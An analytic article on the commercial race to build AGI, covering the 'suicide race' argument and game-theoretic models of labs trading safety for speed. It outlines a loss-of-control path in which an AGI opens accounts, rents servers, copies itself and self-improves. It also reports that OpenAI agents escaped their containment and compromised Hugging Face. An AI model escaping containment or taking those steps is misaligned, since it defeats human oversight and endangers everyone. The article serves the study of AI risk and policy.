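# The race among AGI developers: how it raises existential risk, and whether leaders can be persuaded that it defeats itself

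## The companies, their rivalry and the claim that it defeats itself

A handful of companies are racing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Many of the people who run these companies say that such a system could kill everyone. Critics conclude that the race defeats itself, because the owners and staff of a company that rushes to build a system it cannot control would die with everybody else. This raises the questions of whether competition makes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster more likely, and whether the companies' leaders can be persuaded to slow down.

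### The labs and how they came to compete

Counts of the leading labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, range from two to nine. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, Parekh (2026) judged Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck" in late November, each worth well over a trillion dollars. A month earlier, Benaich (2026) had counted three in *The State of AI Report 2026*, including Google. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, put Anthropic first on an index of model intelligence and Google first on a ranking of the answers people prefer. In August, TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four holders of power, four fates"), written by a Chinese business site, included Elon Musk's xAI as the fourth American leader. Musk had merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and according to Gizmodo (2026) it took the name SpaceXAI in July. The longest list is the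 *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It covers the four American labs above, Meta, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral of France.

The companies define their goal, AGI, in different words. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, has spoken more loosely of a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people typically do, and possibly more. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) quotes both. Several labs see AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. Their reasoning is that a machine that can do any mental work can also do AI research. When OpenAI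 released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind, the first of these companies, in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit counterweight, partly because they feared what Google might do with AGI if it had no competitor. In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over safety and direction. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, set up xAI in 2023 to compete with both OpenAI and Google. Whatever their motives, people who distrusted a leading lab had three times responded by adding another competitor.

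### Why control matters, and why safety can cost time

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Developers don't write a model's goals down as instructions but adjust billions of numbers until its behavior in training looks right. Goals other than the intended ones can produce the same behavior. Getting a system to pursue the intended goals is the problem of alignment, and nobody has solved it for systems more capable than people. A system with the wrong goals would achieve nearly any of them better with more money, more computers and no risk of a shutdown. To get these things, AI Frontiers points out, an AGI could open accounts, rent servers, run copies of itself on them and improve its own design. If it became more powerful than every human institution, people could die because they stood in its way or because it used the land and energy they depend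 on for something else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) stresses that humanity could not learn from such a mistake and try again. People dispute every step of this argument, and no AI system has come close to carrying out the whole sequence, but the early steps have become less hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

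After that escape, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models. Safety slows a company most visibly in this way, when a test or an accident reveals a problem and the company waits while its rivals carry on. It can also slow a company less visibly. Researchers and computers that study whether a model is safe are not making the next model more capable, and a month of testing before release gives a competitor a month in which to release first. Some safety work pays for itself, since customers want a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. Safety and speed conflict most over work that no customer would notice, such as finding out how to control a system that does not exist yet. Competition becomes a dangerous race when each developer gains by arriving earlier and can gain time by spending less on safety. Grey and Segerie class this pressure as a risk amplifier, something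 that makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. Preparation is thin. On "existential safety", the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. These grades do not prove that competition is the cause, since a company with no rivals might neglect the same work because it is hard or earns nothing.

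### "Suicide race"

The slogan "An AGI race is a suicide race" comes from a statement of 20 November 2024 by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) was responding to a US congressional commission that had just recommended a crash program to build AGI, modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb. He argued that a system better than people at AI research could improve itself at a terrifying rate, that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that a race leaves no opportunity to find out. A month earlier, in *The Hopium Wars*, he had explained that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides in a suicide race lose massively if either one finishes.

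Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had already used the phrase in December 2022, as the heading "The suicide race" in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). That section describes a simple game in which everyone loses everything as soon as anyone builds AGI. Players in that game have no reason to hurry, whatever their rivals intend, because building AGI only brings on the disaster.

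Tegmark was writing about the United States and China, and his slogan fits companies less well. A lab that comes second loses customers and investors but isn't conquered, so losing should frighten a company less than it frightens a state. In Time in 2023, Grace described another motive for racing, the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will control everyone's future. The slogan also assumes that the first AGI would almost certainly escape control, and Grace remarked that few people are that pessimistic. Most of the real disagreement is about less certain cases, where the winner might die but might also gain an enormous prize.

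### Two labs and two choices

A small game makes the in-between cases easier to reason about. Labs A and B each choose to slow down or to race. In each cell of the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 4 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though both would have got 4 if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both labs to race. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar matrix to show how advocates of racing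 see the contest between states, and then disputes that view.

Now lower the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A now does better to slow as well, getting 4 instead of 3, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still one, because a lab that slows while its rival races gets 0 instead of 2. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they work together but are tempted to catch a rabbit each instead. Each player wants to cooperate if the other does, but fears being the only one to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma, and argue that the contest between states over superintelligence is one.

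The 5 could become a 3 because the lone racer's own system might kill it. In an example Grace worked through, building costs one unit, a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other, and everyone loses ten if building ends in disaster. With no risk of disaster, a side that builds alone gains nine, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50 percent risk, it can expect to lose one, so holding back is better if the other side also holds back. If the other side builds, however, building has an expected loss of six and holding back a loss of ten. Each side then does best by doing what the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. By the same arithmetic, the change from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt comes at a risk of 45 percent, and above 90 percent building is never the better choice. Grace warned that these payoffs are made up. Extinction is surely worse than ten times the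 cost of a research program, and the worse it is compared with the prize, the smaller the risk needed to change the game.

The payoffs in both tables make rivalry harmful, since each lab gets 4 when both slow and 2 when both race. The tables differ in whether the labs can escape it. In the real race, too, how much racing adds to the danger is a separate question from whether the leaders can be persuaded to stop. Racing might add greatly to the danger while the leaders, caught in a prisoner's dilemma, cannot stop. Or the leaders might be ready to stop while the race adds little danger, because alignment turns out to be easy or because a single company with no rivals would have built the same uncontrollable system a few years later. Evidence that a lab cut its testing short to beat a competitor bears on the risk, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether anyone could have talked the lab's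 chief executive out of it.

### What might move a leader

A leader who is racing might slow down after coming to believe that the risk is higher. That belief lowers the payoff for racing alone in the table. Grace thought that if the danger is great enough, spreading good information might be most of what is needed, just as people avoid eating sand without a treaty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result from a mathematical model of a race to move first. In that model the catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it. A player comparing moving first with being beaten therefore faces the same loss from catastrophe either way, so a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. Much of the disagreement depends on what a leader expects to happen after holding back. Restraint might save the leader's life if it makes restraint by other labs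 likely, but not if a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway.

That makes beliefs about rivals important. With the stag hunt payoffs, a lab does better to slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also slow is above two in three. At two in three, slowing and racing have the same average payoff, 2.67. Leaders can therefore accept everything the critics say about the danger and still race because they doubt a competitor will slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher payoff even if the rival is certain to slow, so no amount of trust is enough. For this reason *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, treats verification and assurance as the hard part once the risk is high enough to make the game a stag hunt.

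Outsiders can also change the payoffs. A penalty of two units on any lab that races alone would turn the 5 into a 3 without changing anyone's opinion about AI. If the law also protected the lab that slows alone, raising its 0 to something above 2, slowing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Legal liability for harm and arrangements to share the prize change the payoffs in similar ways. A common rule, one limit on development that binds every lab, goes further by removing the choice to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which restraint by a single lab achieves much less than such a rule.

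Finally, a leader might get an option that the table leaves out, which is to sign an agreement to slow down that takes effect only if the other lab also signs, and that inspectors can check. If both sign, each gets 4. If either refuses, both go on racing and get 2. Signing can then never leave a lab worse off than refusing, even with the original 5 in the table, so the agreement offers a way out of a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all voiced support for a slowdown on roughly these terms, according to the Future of Life Institute, though no company had committed to move first. The agreement works only if inspectors can catch cheating quickly. Otherwise, a lab that signs and then races in secret still gets the 5, while a rival that keeps to the agreement gets nothing.

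## The argument that the race would kill its winner

People who say that the race would kill its winner do not all give the same reasons. In full, their argument has five premises:

1. A lab that builds AGI will soon have superintelligence, because AGI can improve itself.
2. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
3. Labs in a race will not take the time to find out.
4. A superintelligence that nobody controls would kill everyone, including the people who built it.
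5. The leaders of the labs would rather lose and live than win and die.

The conclusion is that nobody gains by winning, so every leader should stop.

Tegmark mainly stresses the lack of time. He also argues that a race gives companies "every incentive to cede decisions and power to the AI itself", so they may hand over control before any machine takes it. He wants the United States to build controllable tools for fields such as medicine, science and industry instead.

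Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) bases its argument mainly on humans' lack of control over a superintelligence and what it would do as a result. The race matters less to them, as the word "anyone" suggests, because they think even a careful company with no competitors would kill everyone if it used today's methods. They therefore want nations to ban the development of advanced AI worldwide, along with research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky had lost hope in a technical solution years earlier. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that he wrote on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that it was "obvious at this point that humanity isn't going to solve the alignment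 problem".

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, makes the version of the argument that depends least on everyone dying. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the winner would lose what it raced for. Labs hope to replace human workers, whose pay makes up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year. He thinks they also want the power to decide who gets the benefits of superintelligence. Both hopes assume that the owner of an AGI can control it. Aguirre writes in the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that even an obedient system could end up in charge. A chief executive whose competitors take faster and better advice from AGI would have to rely on it too, until the job shrank to clicking "yes, go ahead". He allows that a world of powerful, uncontrolled AIs might be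 a good one to live in, but people would not be running it, so even a leader who wanted power more than survival would lose.

Aguirre sees four ways for a race to end. An agreement or an outside force stops it, one party builds AGI and uses it to stop the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks companies can stop peacefully only if governments step in. Stopping everyone else by force would take overwhelming power, and a government that saw a foreign company about to get it would have strong reasons to steal or wreck the system first. If several racers arrive together, they will have put speed before control, and the AI wins. This reasoning applies better to states than to companies, which cannot use military force against each other. But it does explain why a company would not end the danger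 by arriving first, since rivals a few months behind would still be building the same thing.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises imply that the winner dies, but a leader who quits could die too, because a rival might build the same system anyway. The argument also needs the premise that quitting makes the leader safer.

### One leader's choice

A small calculation shows how much depends on that. It assumes that a leader has a single rival, who will keep racing whatever happens. Winning is worth 1, surviving as the loser 0.8 and death 0, and each lab has a 50 percent chance of winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a similar game, but in that game both sides choose what to do.

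Suppose that racing makes catastrophe 30 percent likely, whoever wins. The leader then has a 70 percent chance of surviving and gets 0.9 on average if it does, so racing is worth 0.63. If the leader drops out, the rival no longer has a close competitor and may take more care. Suppose this lowers the risk to 20 percent. The leader then has an 80 percent chance of surviving as the loser, an outcome worth 0.8, so stopping is worth 0.64, very slightly more than racing. Small changes in the assumptions would reverse the answer.

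| Value of losing | Risk if the leader races | Risk if the leader stops | Racing is worth | Stopping is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 30% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 0.525 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0% | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

If dropping out leaves the risk at 30 percent, racing is clearly the better choice. It is also better if losing is worth only 0.5, even if the leader's departure would remove the danger altogether. A very high risk does not by itself make dropping out better. At 90 percent both choices are dreadful, but racing is still better if the rival is just as dangerous alone.

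If losing is worth 0.8, quitting has to raise the leader's chance of survival by at least an eighth, here from 70 to about 79 percent. If losing is worth 0.5, quitting has to raise that chance by at least half, which is impossible from 70 percent. In a field of five equal labs, with losing again worth 0.8, the leader has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so quitting would need to cut the risk only from 30 to 26.5 percent. But the four remaining labs would still be racing one another, so they would have less reason to relax than a single remaining rival would.

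The argument that they would die too gives leaders a good reason to want the whole race to end, but by itself it isn't enough to make any one of them quit alone.

### Reasons to race anyway

A leader who believes the risk is small can race without being inconsistent. If losing is worth 0.8, racing is better than stopping at any risk below 11 percent, even if stopping would make everyone safe. Critics can reply that the leader has no grounds for such a low estimate. Kraus, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, found that their case for doom rests on unsettled questions, but unsettled questions do not justify confidence in the opposite answer. Critics can also object to the gamble itself. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and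 carry a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives, and any sane passenger would refuse. The leader of a lab resembles the driver, with eight billion passengers. A 5 percent risk to all of them amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while most of the gain from being first goes to one company. This is a strong moral objection because it shows that racing wrongs other people, but it does not show that racing defeats itself, since a selfish leader might still come out ahead.

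Many people in the industry could say that someone else will build it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares consider why anyone would build a machine that kills its builders in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on their book's website. They suggest a cynic would answer that the builders expect others to do it if they don't, and "might as well get rich before they die". They think simple game theory often misreads human psychology, but that this answer may contain a little truth. In the calculation, the cynic is right whenever quitting doesn't change the risk. But nobody would build the system if all the labs stopped, so the excuse may justify refusing to stop alone but not opposing a rule that applies to every lab. The excuse is weakest for the leading lab, because if it is several months ahead, its quitting delays the first dangerous system by several months. Aguirre expects countries to make the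 same excuse, with Americans naming China as the rival.

Leaders may also believe that their own lab is safer. Suppose a leader thinks that a catastrophe is 20 percent likely if their own lab wins the race and 40 percent likely if the rival wins, but that the rival's risk would fall to 30 percent without competition. Suppose also that each lab is equally likely to win, and that the leader values a catastrophe at 0, their own safe win at 1 and a safe win by the rival at 0.8. Racing is then worth 0.64 and stopping 0.56. Some formal models also add a savior premium, an extra reward for being the one who gets it right. But two leaders cannot both run the safer lab. If this leader's lab is really as dangerous as the rival's, racing is worth only 0.54, and stopping would have been better. Aguirre thinks that every racer is betting on being the best holder of the power. Häggström sees this in Dario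 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his view, Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ends with Amodei as a kind of superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. That is one critic's reading of Amodei's motives, and it does not show whether Anthropic is safer.

The last excuse for racing is that losing is as bad as death. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes the claim that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button". On this view, a side that comes second to a controlled superintelligence is finished, so only a risk of doom well above 50 percent could deter it from racing. If losing were worth 0, the same as death, stopping would also be worth 0, and any chance of winning would be better. But the head of a company that comes second normally keeps a large fortune and an ordinary life. Losing would be as bad as death only if the winner used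 superintelligence to dominate everyone else. A leader who fears that from a rival should expect the rival to fear it too, which gives both a reason to want limits on what any winner could do.

### Haste for the sake of people alive now

Another defense of haste accepts that the risk may be high. Nearly everyone alive today will die within decades whatever the labs do, so the warning "you would die too" applies to waiting as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which surprised many people because his earlier work had helped make human extinction a subject of serious study. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence under human control might cure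 most of what kills them.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately then offers more expected years than never launching if the chance of success is above 40 in 1,400, or about 3 percent, so the risk of death can be as high as about 97 percent. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against concluding that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, since the calculation leaves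 out much that matters. The figure also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the present 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

Developers could also delay the launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 2.5 percent of the people waiting die each year. Suppose that the risk is 50 percent and a year's work cuts it by a tenth, to 45 percent. Waiting a year then improves a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 to about 54 percent. If the risk is 15 percent, a year's work lowers it only to 13.5 percent, and waiting reduces the person's chance from 85 to about 84 percent. With these numbers, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 19 percent. Bostrom's own results for a range of cases are as follows.

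| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | wait 8 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

The best waiting time depends heavily on people's attitudes to time and risk. If people care 3 percent less about each further year into the future, the best choice at a 50 percent risk with 1 percent yearly progress moves from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now. In a more cautious version, Bostrom also assumes that most people would value a second century of life less than the first. Starting from a 50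 percent risk with 10 percent yearly progress, the best choice is then to wait 8.4 years and launch with a 20.6 percent chance of killing everybody.

Safety work might also speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's examples, it cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first few months, 25 percent for the following year and 5 percent for some years after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause between having AGI and deploying it widely is 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that governments would carry out a pause well, because it might come too early, drive the work to less scrupulous developers or turn into a permanent ban. He also says that his calculations do not by themselves support any policy.

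Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI lab Anthropic, described the argument in his newsletter the same month and summed it up as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

### Replies to Bostrom

Most critics attacked the decision to count only people who already exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where much of the debate took place, thought this assumption settles the answer in advance. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold this view all things considered. He was working out one part of a more complicated ethics, and he thought governments in practice behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future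 people.

The assumption matters because even a small concern for later generations is enough to remove most of the hurry. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt its model and calculated how long people would wait if they gave up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of those generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent, and people would still expect to live another thousand years.

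In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, people alive now want their children to be happy, the world not to end and the world around them to make sense. Bostrom agreed, but replied that worry about children favors delay while worry about aging parents favors haste, and that AI might help people understand their world better than they do now. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubted that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent at all. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Better odds would not answer this objection, because it concerns who may take the gamble.

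The LessWrong user cousin_it pointed out that Bostrom's model includes long life and sudden death but no fate worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the superintelligence. Other critics asked why everybody would get the new medicine, and why nobody could develop it without superintelligence. Bostrom conceded that progress against aging by other means would justify a longer wait. In the example with the 1.3-year pause, which assumes a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause would grow to 6.3 years if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before launch. He did not estimate how likely such progress is.

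### Whether the timing argument supports racing

Bostrom's calculation leaves out rivals and assumes that somebody chooses a single launch date for the whole world, with nearly everyone alive sharing the benefit. A lab leader who hopes to live another thousand years could therefore do so just as well through a competitor's success. In the one-leader calculation, this moves the value of losing from 0.8 toward 1, and at 1 stopping is better whenever it lowers the risk at all. The hope of a longer life gives a leader reason to want superintelligence soon, but little reason to insist on building it first.

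Self-interest could still make leaders bolder than humanity as a whole should be. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the dangers that build up while people wait. For humanity, the dangers of waiting are other causes of extinction, and Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. For selfish people, they also include dying of ordinary causes, so selfish people should accept even greater risks. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old, the sick and the poor among them have the most to gain from haste. Most heads of leading labs are rich and middle-aged, and by the same reasoning, selfish people who are comfortable and secure should prefer to wait longer.

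The pause that Bostrom favors would also come when competition is fiercest. He likes the idea of a leading lab using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead. A lab with a three-month lead could complete less than a fifth of a 1.3-year pause before a rival caught up. To finish the pause safely, it would need the rival to pause too.

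## Models in which companies race towards a disaster they foresee

Labs choose whether to race and how careful to be, and each lab's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists and philosophers have built models in which these choices together create a danger that all the labs foresee but none of them wants. The models can show which assumptions produce this outcome and what would have to be different for the labs to avoid it. They cannot measure the danger of the real race, because the modelers choose the numbers.

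### Giving up safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, which later authors still cite, of several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, and its safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended. At a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

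A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. It gets 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins if the enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if the enmity is 1. A leader who values a rival's success at 0.8 has an enmity of 0.2.

Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the best team's lead over the runner-up Δ. The best team wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. If it chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking therefore gives the runner-up a chance of at most s − Δ of a success worth 1. Staying behind gives it a chance of s of a rival's success, worth 1 − e. The runner-up stays behind as long as

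s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The best team therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the enmity is only 0.5, it can choose a level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. To win, the runner-up would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and a 30 percent chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 60 percent chance of the best team succeeding, an outcome it values half as much. The best team wins in both cases, but less safely than it would without competition.

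This also explains why more teams make the race more dangerous. When there are more teams, the best one is likely to have a rival close behind. Its average lead is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the whole range of capability and n is the number of teams. That is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, all of them choose the same safety level and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, such as 0.01, raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The same cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, but only if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when s is μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). If either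 formula gives a result above 1, the team chooses full safety. When μ is 2, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, and usually it would not. A team that knows only that it is weak has a reason to cut safety, but it will win only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows everyone's capability, the winner cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than all the teams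 being weak.

However, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if both enmity and μ are low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because the best of five teams is seldom weak enough to take risks.

In every version, the danger falls as μ rises. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. Near a μ of 0, skimping decides everything and no team takes any precautions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) similarly found that races between states to adopt a dangerous military technology are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory.

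The results of *Racing to the Precipice* depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this, because they think that even a careful lab with no rivals would fail. Under this assumption all the danger comes from competition, so the model cannot show how much danger would remain without a race. The second assumption is that teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and never revise them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that in such a static race no developer can watch a rival slow down and then do the same. The harm in the table comes from knowing who is ahead, whereas knowing whether a rival has stopped may make stopping easier.

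### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model each firm as dividing limited resources between speed and safety, which is closer to how a company plans. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but slows the firm down. In their model, if the industry's total resources stay the same but are divided among more firms, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

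A simple contest illustrates why crowding can have this effect. Suppose a firm's chance of arriving first equals its share of all spending on speed, and its safety work matters only if it arrives first. With two equal firms, a firm that spends 1 percent more on speed raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points, and its safety work has a 50 percent chance of mattering. With five equal firms, the same increase adds about 0.16 points, and the safety work has a 20 percent chance of mattering. Both kinds of spending become less useful to the firm, but safety work loses much more of its value.

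A firm can expect to gain by achieving AGI until the number of firms exceeds what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size. Beyond that size, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value (a loss on average, weighted by probability).

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that doom is worth −300 to every firm. If the risk of doom is 15 percent, arriving first is worth 85 − 45, or 40. At 25 percent it is worth nothing, and at 30 percent it is worth 70 − 90, or −20. If new entrants push the risk from 15 to 30 percent, the group of firms has passed the critical size. But if a rival arrives first at a 30 percent risk, a firm gets −90, because it faces the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. It would rather lose 20 than 90, so it keeps racing. All the firms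 would be better off if none of them built AGI, which would leave each with 0.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the authors, gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches. Firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, she said, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita concluded that leaders of AI companies who ask for regulation while they spend billions on the race need not be acting out of public spirit, because a common rule also relieves each firm of the pressure to give up safety.

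More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom once AGI arrives also depends on the critical size. They lower that risk in a market below the critical size, presumably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has a reason to protect the gain, and raise it in a market above that size. Limits on computing power would therefore delay AGI but could make it less safe in an industry with few competitors.

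A firm in this model can also influence its rivals by committing to a slower and safer course. If they believe the commitment, they slow down as well, and all the firms may end up better off, but it is difficult to make rivals believe it. Without a commitment that others can trust, each firm takes its rivals' spending as given and has no reason to expect its own caution to change that spending.

The finding that more firms make the race riskier is open to doubt, since one of its three authors had earlier reached the opposite result (Polborn, 2025). *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* models players who each choose how strictly to limit a technology. If any player's limits are looser than some unknown threshold, the technology kills everyone. A player with stricter limits than the least careful one gives up a chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them end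 up with the same limits. How strict those limits can be depends only on the most reckless player, the one who values victory most relative to survival.

In this game, additional players usually make recklessness less attractive. A player with many rivals gains little by taking slightly more risk, but whoever takes more risk than the rest endangers everyone, including themselves, whether they win or lose. Two rivals are therefore the most dangerous number, as long as the players value the prize less than survival. By Polborn's formula, three rivals are more dangerous than two once the prize is worth more to them than survival.

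The results differ because *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a lab's carelessness matters only if that lab arrives first, while Polborn's earlier model assumes that it matters even if the lab loses. Real labs can probably cause harm in both ways, since a company in third place could lose control of a system during testing. Merging several labs might therefore reduce the danger or increase it, and neither result is strong enough to settle which. In both models, rivalry is worse than having a single developer.

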